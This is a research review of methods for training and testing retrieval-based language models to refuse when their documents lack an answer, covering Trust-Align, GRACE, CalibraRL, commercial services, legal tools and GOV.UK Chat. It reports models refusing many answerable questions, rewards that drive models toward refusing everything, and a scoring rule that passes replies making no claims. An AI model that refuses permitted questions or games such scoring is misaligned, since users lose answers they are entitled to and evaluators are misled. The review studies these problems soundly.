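Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) present a training method called Trust-Align in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. They trained models on pairs of replies to the same question and documents, with one reply better than the other. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

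One supported claim is enough to make a question answerable. A text search first finds the claim's text in the documents, and a separate model then judges whether the passage supports the claim. The second step rules out coincidental matches. For example, one question asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the answer is 38. A retrieved passage mentions "38 miles" of the Appalachian Trail, which matches the text but doesn't answer the question.

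The researchers took about 10,000 questions from three public datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions with many answers) and ELI5 (requests for explanations). They combined each question with different mixes of relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 cases. For the unanswerable cases, they chose documents that resembled the useful ones but supported none of the claims.

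GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies from the supported claims, with citations. If the documents supported no claim, the preferred reply was a fixed refusal. To get the worse replies, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same question sets and collected about 41,000 of its faulty replies. These included 13,067 answers to unanswerable questions and 8,786 refusals of answerable ones, so the pairs could teach a model to avoid both errors. The rest had inaccurate answers or poor citations. The final training set has 19,000 pairs, chosen from the most serious errors.

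The preferred reply contains only supported claims, so it doesn't teach the model to point out what is missing when the documents support only part of an answer.

### What Trust-Score measures

Song and colleagues evaluate models with Trust-Score, the average of three scores.

The refusal score averages two F1 values, one for refusing and one for answering, both calculated over questions rather than overlapping words. The refusal F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused.

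The correctness score counts only reference claims that the documents support. Suppose a reference answer has three claims and the documents support two. A model that gives one of those two, plus the third from memory, scores 1/2. An ordinary measure, which counts all three claims, would give it 2/3 and so reward it for answering from memory.

The citation score measures whether the cited documents support each statement and whether each citation is needed.

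The refusal score needs a baseline because a model that treats every question alike still scores above zero. Of the 948 ASQA questions in the test, 610 are answerable. If a model answers everything, its F1 for answering is 2 × 610/(948 + 610), or 78.3%, and its F1 for refusing is zero, so it scores 39.2. A model that refuses everything scores 26.3. On QAMPARI, where only 295 of 1,000 questions are answerable, always answering scores 22.8 and always refusing scores 41.4.

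### What Trust-Align changed

The paper reports the share of questions each model answered and its refusal score, which together determine the false-refusal and missed-refusal rates. Below are the resulting rates on ASQA for two models, first with two example replies in the prompt and then after Trust-Align.

| Model | Answered | False refusals | Missed refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 1.5% | 98% | 0.3% |
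| Llama 3 8B, Trust-Align | 56.4% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 92.1% | 3% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Trust-Align | 59.5% | 29% | 38% |

With prompting alone, one model refused almost every question and the other answered almost every question. After training, both answered close to 64% of questions, which was the true share of answerable ones. Training also made them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The rates of refusing answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones added up to 98 and 85 for the two models before training, and about 67 for both afterwards.

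The trained models still refused about 30% of the questions they should have answered. The trained Llama 3 8B did worse on the other two datasets, falsely refusing about 50% of the answerable questions in QAMPARI and 65% in ELI5. But its Trust-Score rose from 25 to 55 on QAMPARI and from 15 to 45 on ELI5.

A model can therefore get a high Trust-Score while refusing many questions that the documents answer. On ExpertQA, a dataset that Trust-Align did not train on, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 scored nearly the same, 54.85 and 54.69. The documents supported an answer to about 31% of the questions, but Llama answered 16% and GPT-4 answered 72%.

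Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B learned to refuse from the unanswerable questions in their training set. When Song and colleagues left those questions out, both models answered every question in ASQA. Training the models to prefer better replies over worse ones seems to have mattered less for refusals. Llama 3 8B's refusal score was 66.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no worse replies, and 65.5 after DPO, which does use them. Its citation score was 81.0 after fine-tuning and 88.3 after DPO.

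### What different rewards encourage

Reinforcement learning can train a model without a preferred reply for each question. The model writes several replies, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely, so the result depends on what the program scores highly.

In the earlier worked example, the documents lacked the answers to 30 of the 100 questions. These are the total rewards for the model that answered everything, the instructed model (which refused 32 times), and a model that always refuses.

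| What earns 1 point | Answers everything | Answers selectively | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any right answer or any refusal | 76 | 92 | 100 |
| Any right answer | 76 | 60 | 0 |
| A right answer from the documents, or a refusal when they lack the answer | 66 | 84 | 30 |

If every refusal earns a point, refusing is never worse than answering, and training pushes the model towards refusing everything. If only right answers earn points, the model should always guess, as Kalai and colleagues argued about benchmarks, and training reinforces guessing each time a guess is right. The third reward gives points for right answers, and for refusals only when the documents lack the answer. It is the only one of the three that gives the highest total to a model that answers when the documents contain the answer and refuses when they don't, but it requires a label for every training question showing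 whether the answer is there.

### GRACE

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made such labels without extra human work. They started from HotpotQA and QASPER (which contains questions about research papers), two question sets that already mark the necessary evidence.

They ran five search methods on each question, from one that always supplied the right passages to one that picked passages at random. They split each method's results in half. In one half, they made sure the evidence was present, replacing the lowest-ranked passages with it if necessary. In the other, they removed the evidence and added distractors. Because the passages vary in how closely they match the question, a model can't succeed just by checking whether they are on topic.

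The model must either quote the evidence or mark it as insufficient, and then give an answer. The reward has four levels.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgement about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly marks the evidence as insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus a bonus for matching the reference evidence and answer |

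The bonus makes the model favour answering. If the evidence is sufficient with probability s, and the bonus averages c when it is, then quoting evidence earns 0.5 + s(1 + c) on average and marking it as insufficient earns 1.5 − s. Quoting therefore earns more when s is greater than 1/(2 + c). This threshold is one half with no bonus and falls to one third with a bonus of 1.

GRACE's "abstention" is also looser than a refusal, because the model may still answer from memory after marking the evidence as insufficient, and that answer does not affect the reward. Zhao and colleagues want users to see a best guess with a warning. The company's software would have to hide that guess under a context-only instruction.

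### GRACE's results

The main test supplied three passages per question. A judge model scored the answers, and abstentions counted as correct when the evidence was missing.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, prompt only | Qwen3-4B, GRACE | Llama 8B, prompt only | Llama 8B, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER, evidence present | 78.83% | 74.25% | 70.58% | 70.08% |
| QASPER, evidence missing | 42.23% | 74.90% | 30.68% | 74.50% |
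| HotpotQA, evidence present | 89.53% | 91.55% | 27.36% | 88.85% |
| HotpotQA, evidence missing | 60.78% | 66.18% | 89.22% | 44.61% |

For Qwen on QASPER, GRACE raised correct abstentions from 42.23% to 74.90% of the 251 unanswerable questions, a gain of 82, but lost 55 right answers among the 1,200 answerable ones. The net gain was 27 correct responses across 1,451 questions. At the same rates, GRACE would produce a net loss in a collection where nearly every question had an answer.

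The paper also highlights a rise in Qwen's exact matches with the reference answer on answerable HotpotQA questions, from 17.57% to 65.20%. The judge's scores on the same questions rose by only two points, so the untrained model had mostly given the right answer in other words, and GRACE taught it the expected format.

Llama's results on HotpotQA went in the opposite direction from Qwen's on QASPER, although the paper describes the two models' trends as similar. Before GRACE training, Llama abstained far too often, much as Llama 3 8B had before Trust-Align. Training more than tripled its accuracy on answerable questions but halved its correct abstentions.

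Some of the differences may come from the prompt. The untrained models were given three worked examples, while GRACE was given its own detailed instructions with no examples. GRACE was also trained on questions from the same two sets. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so Qwen's overall gain on HotpotQA, 17 questions out of 500, may be partly due to chance.

When Qwen was trained on simpler data, with only the evidence in sufficient cases and only arbitrary distractors in insufficient ones, its overlap with the reference evidence fell from 70 to 45 on a 100-point scale. Correct abstentions fell by only about 13 out of 204. The mixed passages therefore seem to have helped mainly with finding the right sentences to quote.

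### Methods that do well on one half of the test

Zhao and colleagues compared GRACE with other methods on the same HotpotQA questions.

| Method | Right, evidence present | Abstained, evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align on Qwen3-4B | 11.49% | 96.57% |
| ARENA on Qwen3-4B | 90.54% | 38.73% |
| DeepSeek-chat, ordinary prompt | 68.92% | 75.98% |
| DeepSeek-chat, SuRe prompt | 84.12% | 0.98% |
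| GRACE on Qwen3-4B | 91.55% | 66.18% |

The Trust-Align model refused nearly every question it should have refused but answered few of the others correctly, which the paper calls over-alignment. Not every Trust-Align model does this, since a released version with 3 billion parameters scored 44.59% and 67.16% in the same test. Trust-Align also trains models to write long, cited answers to other kinds of question, so this test puts it at a disadvantage.

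ARENA, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, uses a reward that doesn't account for missing evidence. Its results fit the second row of the reward table. A released 8-billion-parameter version abstained on none of the 204 unanswerable questions.

SuRe shows that a prompt can have the same effect without any training. The method prompts the model to summarise the passages in support of candidate answers, which assumes that the passages contain an answer. With this prompt, DeepSeek-chat answered 45 more of the 296 answerable questions correctly but correctly abstained 153 fewer times.

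Abstention rates also depend on what counts as an abstention. The agent Search-R1 almost never refused in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, but it abstained on 47.55% of the unanswerable questions in this test. Here, a request for another search counted as an abstention and ended the attempt, whereas Chandradevan and colleagues let the agent keep searching.

### CalibraRL and confidence

Fixed rewards give all wrong answers the same score, however confident they are, and all refusals the same score, even when the model could usually have answered. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies both rewards.

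They measure confidence as the average probability that the model assigned to each token in its answer. If c is that confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for answering is

2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)².

A wrong answer gets a reward of −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.13 at 50%, while a right answer gets 0.995 and 0.875. Lower confidence reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, but the reward never rises above −1.

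The reward for refusing depends on the model's other replies to the same question. During training, the model writes 32 replies to each question, and the program counts the right and wrong answers among them. From these counts, the program estimates the probability q that the model would be right less than half the time when it answers. Refusing earns a reward of 0.5(2q − 1).

Suppose 28 of the 32 replies are refusals, one is right and three are wrong. If we initially assume that every accuracy level is equally likely, q is about 0.81, so each refusal gets a reward of 0.31. If three were right and one wrong instead, each refusal would get a reward of −0.31. If all 32 replies are refusals, the model learns nothing from that question because there is nothing to compare.

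This is close to the break-even rule with L = 1, applied question by question. TruthRL, an earlier method, uses the plain version, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. "Binary", another comparison method, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. The reported measures imply the following results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Refused |
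|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Binary | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

As expected from the reward table, Binary almost eliminated refusals. It also produced the most correct answers, so it would be the best choice if wrong answers did little harm.

CalibraRL's answers were right 68.65% of the time, compared with 63.48% for TruthRL. But it answered fewer questions, giving about 7 fewer right answers and 7 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the two methods are practically equal at L = 1. The gains were more convincing with Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL.

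The paper also reports "truthfulness", the share of replies that are either right or refusals, which is the first reward in the earlier table. A model that always refused would score 100%, so Zhang and colleagues advise reading truthfulness alongside the other measures.

Removing either the confidence penalty or the variable refusal reward lowered average accuracy on answered questions by less than two points, and each version was trained only once. The full method brought stated confidence closer to accuracy. On Natural Questions, the average gap between the two fell from 32 to 19 points for Llama, which is still large enough to make its stated confidence unreliable.

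CalibraRL's reward compares answers with a reference answer, without checking whether a document supports them. A correct answer from memory gets the same reward as one from the text, so CalibraRL does not teach a model to follow a strict source restriction. It suits a developer who wants the lenient instruction, which allows confident answers from either source.

### Caution comes before accuracy

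*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply the scoring program could not read. Under this scheme, a model earns more reward on average by answering than by refusing whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right.

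Even this small reward for refusing had a large effect. In the adopted version, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, asked without documents, fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Another small model, MiMo-7B, gave far fewer wrong answers within the first 40 training steps, but its right answers rose substantially only after that. Refusing is probably easier to learn than new facts or better reasoning because the same short reply works for many questions. A developer who stopped training early could end up with a model that had learned only to refuse.

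Long replies based on a document earned the reward only if every claim had support. Qwen3-4B's pass rate on the public FACTS Grounding questions rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, but its replies shrank from an average of 8.5 claims to 4.2. The share of supported claims also rose, from 83.6% to 93.1%, so brevity doesn't explain the whole gain. The scoring also passed any reply with no claims, which the original benchmark's eligibility check was meant to prevent. When Wang and colleagues rewarded replies for making more claims, the replies got longer and less accurate.

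### When the refusal instruction disappears

Wang and colleagues also tested whether trained refusals depend on the prompt. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from every prompt at test time, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

In the main results, trained models had recognised between 74% and 97% of the unanswerable questions. If training had taught them a general habit of checking whether a question can be answered, they should have kept some of that habit without the instruction. They seem instead to have learned to refuse when the prompt tells them to, and may be no more cautious by default than they were before training.

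Other explanations depend on what a refusal earned in the half of the training prompts without the instruction, which the paper doesn't specify. If it earned nothing, the reward encouraged the model to refuse only when told to, which would explain the zero. If it earned the usual 0.1, the model may never have refused on those prompts during training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces.

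The paper also does not say which model or test questions produced this result, and it gives no score for the same model with the instruction restored. The unanswerable questions elsewhere in the paper are general questions and maths problems without documents. Noticing that a maths problem has no solution is a different task from noticing that five passages do not state a fee.

Results from larger models suggest that a model can refuse without an explicit instruction about refusing. Joren and colleagues' prompt restricted models to the source but gave no such instruction, yet the models often declined to answer when the context was insufficient. The models' developers may have trained them on many more kinds of prompt. The source restriction may also have been enough to prompt a refusal.

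The other training studies can't show whether models learned caution or only obedience, because their test prompts also included an instruction to refuse or warn. A better experiment would give the same document questions to a trained and an untrained model under four prompts: the instruction used in training, a paraphrase of it, a source restriction alone, and no instruction. A model that had learned caution would refuse about equally often under all four. A model that had learned only to obey the refusal instruction would refuse less often under the last two prompts, which omit it. If the model had learned to react to one fixed sentence, it would also refuse less often under the paraphrase.

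Wang and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit refusal instruction in the system prompt, which is sensible even on weak evidence because it takes little effort. It can be useful for refusals to depend on the instruction, since one model would then serve both strict and lenient applications. But a prompt edit that seems harmless could also remove the trained refusals without any change to the model. This might happen if a developer switched to Clarifai's template, which forbids prior knowledge but has no refusal clause.

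## Observations of working systems

In a finished product, a refusal can come from the search step, the prompt, the model or a filter that checks replies. Outside testers usually see only the reply, so when a system does its own searching, their tests show how often it answers or refuses but rarely which part was responsible. Some of these tests use questions from real users. Even EnterpriseRAG, which drew mostly on the logs of working systems, supplied the documents itself.

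### Three commercial services and 18 missing answers

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested document-answering services from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai in August 2026. All three authors are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai.

They took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test set, SimpleQA-Verified, and collected one web document for each. They uploaded the same documents to every service and asked every question three times. When they checked the documents, they found no answers to 18 questions. They hadn't planned these gaps but kept them as a test of missed refusals, which gave 54 trials per service. Three judge models from different companies marked the answers with each service's identity hidden, and all three agreed on 98.9% of them.

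| Service | Right, all questions | Refused | Right, when it answered | Answered despite a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

The services were almost equally accurate when they answered, so they differed mainly in when they refused. CustomGPT.ai refused in 289 of the trials where the collection contained the answer, or about 10%. The reported rates imply about 2% for OpenAI and almost none for Google. Adding these rates to the last column, as with the RefusalBench models, gives scores of about 24 for OpenAI, 27 for CustomGPT.ai and 98 for Google. Refusing at random would score 100. With only 18 gaps, the difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai is too small to rank them.

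Some of CustomGPT.ai's 289 refusals may have been correct given what its search returned. The service gave no citations in 258 of them, which the paper takes to mean that the search found nothing. This is uncertain, because a refusal may not need citations even when the search found something.

The prompts also differed. Those for OpenAI's and Google's services included an instruction to answer from the documents and a refusal clause. CustomGPT.ai's service takes its instruction from a project setting, and the researchers discovered afterwards that it had never received the clause. It still refused most often, while Google's service almost never refused despite having the clause. The services also ran on different models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and used different search systems, so these results don't show whether the clause works.

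### How the price of a wrong answer changes the ranking

Do Rosario and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −4 for a wrong answer. Under the break-even rule, a service scored this way should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. They also deducted 4 points for any answer to a gap question, even a right one, because they reasoned that it could not have come from the documents. Google gave 53 answers to gap questions, of which 33 were right. OpenAI gave 12 and CustomGPT.ai gave 9, and each got 6 right.

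This extra penalty affects the ranking. The table gives the average score per question under several penalties. The rows marked "penalised" are the published scores. The other rows, except the first, are recalculated from the paper's counts, with one point for each right answer to a gap question.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right answers to gap questions | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
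| 0 | Rewarded | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.866 |
| 1 | Rewarded | 0.929 | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| 1 | Penalised | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 4 | Rewarded | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.777 |
| 4 | Penalised | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 9 | Rewarded | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.665 |
| 9 | Penalised | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

With no penalty, Google's service comes first because it answers nearly everything. The paper reports that OpenAI's service leads at every penalty from 1 to 9. If right answers from memory earn a point, Google's service leads at a penalty of 1, and OpenAI's overtakes it at about 1.8.

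CustomGPT.ai overtakes Google at a penalty of about 5.6 under the published scoring, but only at about 13 under the other. At a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai, which is the authors' own product, beats Google only because of the extra deduction in the published scoring. However, it never comes first under either scoring, and the authors have released their logs so that others can check the results. At the main penalty of 4, OpenAI's lead over CustomGPT.ai was statistically significant, while its lead over Google narrowly missed significance. The difference between Google and CustomGPT.ai could easily be due to chance.

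The argument for the extra charge is that a service filling gaps from memory will invent answers about a company's private documents, which its model has never seen. Do Rosario and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and they did not test private documents. Canedo's results with the wrong facts and a permissive prompt make the hypothesis plausible.

### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial tools that answer lawyers' questions from legal databases. They wrote more than 200 questions and registered them publicly before the test. They pasted the questions into each tool between March and May 2024 and marked the replies by hand.

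| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

A reply counts as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. Incomplete replies include refusals, replies that miss the point and replies that make factual claims without citations. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete replies 62% of the time, so it refused at most that often.

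Many of those refusals may also have been correct. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on articles by its publisher's own lawyers, which probably did not answer many of the questions, while the other two tools could search the case law and statutes needed for every question. But even with its narrow collection and frequent non-answers, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated nearly as often as it answered accurately.

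Westlaw's higher hallucination rate may be partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. As in FACTS Grounding, one false claim was enough to fail an answer.

In one reply, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The search may have returned an old case that the model followed faithfully, or the old rule may have come from the model's training data. A context-only instruction would prevent the second error but not the first, and a tester can't tell from the answer alone which error occurred.

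These figures are also old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the researchers seem to have tested earlier versions of the products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) complains more generally that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers particular tools at one point in time.

In research systems, researchers can measure how much the search step matters by replacing it and keeping the same model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares eight combinations of two search methods and four models on European data-protection law and a national civil code. On the 168 civil-code questions, switching from keyword search to search by meaning cut the share of Mixtral-8x7B's answers with an unsupported claim from 41.1% to 13.7%. The same switch raised GPT-5's share from 8.3% to 22.0%. Someone comparing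 two finished products from the outside could easily attribute such a difference to the model or the prompt.

### A government chatbot

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British public services from published government guidance. According to an October 2025 record from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, the prompt instructs the model, then Claude Sonnet 4, to ignore its training data. A second check by a language model can block a reply before the user sees it. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that the chatbot gives a partial answer when the guidance does not contain a complete one.

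The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If accuracy is measured only on the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

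Neither error figure corresponds to the error measures used so far. Inaccurate answers often cover only part of the question, so a partial answer that states what it leaves out might count as inaccurate. The 12 unanswered questions may include false refusals, but also questions that the guidance doesn't cover or that users phrased ambiguously. The team added clarifying questions after noticing that some ambiguous questions got no answer.

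The team credits the rise in accuracy to its data scientists and to better models. It also changed the document filtering, search, question sorting and prompt during development, so the figures can't show how much of the rise came from the instruction to use only GOV.UK guidance.

In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) independently tested the GOV.UK chatbot and found errors that a context-only instruction should ideally prevent (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). LITRG asked whether capital gains tax was due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot answered no, although tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. LITRG also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter fuel payment. The chatbot again answered no, although the £35,000 limit applies to total income and the user had mentioned only a pension. It then recommended checking,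 but a hurried reader might stop at "no". This error is close to what Mohammadi calls strengthening, where the model drops a condition.

LITRG thought the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, but its sample was small and covered only tax. The cause of the capital gains error is unclear. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot's documents do not include the tax authority's detailed manuals. The necessary rule might have been missing from the documents, the search might have failed to find it, or the model might have left it out of its answer.

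### Satisfied users and wrong answers

Organisations often judge a chatbot by its user ratings, which are a poor guide to whether it refuses at the right times. In a follow-up survey on GOV.UK Chat, for example, 73% of users found it useful and 64% were satisfied.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 599 people saw 18 prepared exchanges with correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusing some questions did not make a system's other answers more credible to participants.

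Some refusals included a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, as context-only refusals usually do. Giving a reason raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The questions were general and the participants had nothing at stake, so a taxpayer who later received a bill might feel differently about a false answer. But a company that adjusts its prompt to raise satisfaction scores could make its system answer more questions it should refuse.

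### A campus tutor seen from inside

A system's operators can trace a refusal further than its users can. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a pilot at the University of Lethbridge that answers students' questions from their course materials.

A possible replacement for one system's answering step was tested on 12 prepared cases with fixed passages. The new set-up had to quote its evidence, and a program withheld any reply whose quotations or citations failed its checks. Nine replies passed. Two of the three withheld replies lacked evidence, but the third was to a follow-up question that the passages answered, so withholding it was a false refusal.

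One of the nine accepted replies turned a conditional benefit of holding cash into a guarantee. An exact quotation shows that a passage exists, but the answer built on the passage can still overstate it. The set-up changed the model, prompt, reply format and checks all at once, and the university did not adopt it. Twelve cases show that these errors happen, but are far too few to estimate how often.

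Shapiro and Lindemann ran 400 scripted conversation turns with the tutor in service, across five courses. In 93 of them, the search found no suitable passage. Twelve of these were deliberate refusals of questions outside the permitted module, and 15 were follow-ups to quiz questions. The other 66 covered 24 topics, and the researchers found material on 19 of those topics when they searched in plain terms. Most of these failures therefore probably came from searching with the student's wording, and rewriting the refusal clause would not have fixed them.

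In an audit of ten selected requests, every citation led to a real source, but the source fully supported only three replies and contradicted two.

### Complaints from developers

Developers' forum posts show which problems bother them, but not how common those problems are. In *Restricting prior internal knowledge for RAG*, a Hugging Face thread, jasonisaac asks how to stop Mistral-7B from answering questions outside the documents, which it does even though the prompt forbids external knowledge and specifies a refusal sentence. Another user reports the same problem regardless of the prompt.

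In andrasaponyi's OpenAI forum thread *Out-of-context questions in retrieval-augmented generation*, a developer using GPT-3.5 reports that a similar instruction works most of the time in English but not in other languages. Adding a step that asks the model whether the question is answerable works somewhat better, but it rejects too many questions that could be answered. Both models are obsolete, and neither developer gives any counts. Still, a team that tests its prompt only in English would miss failures in other languages.
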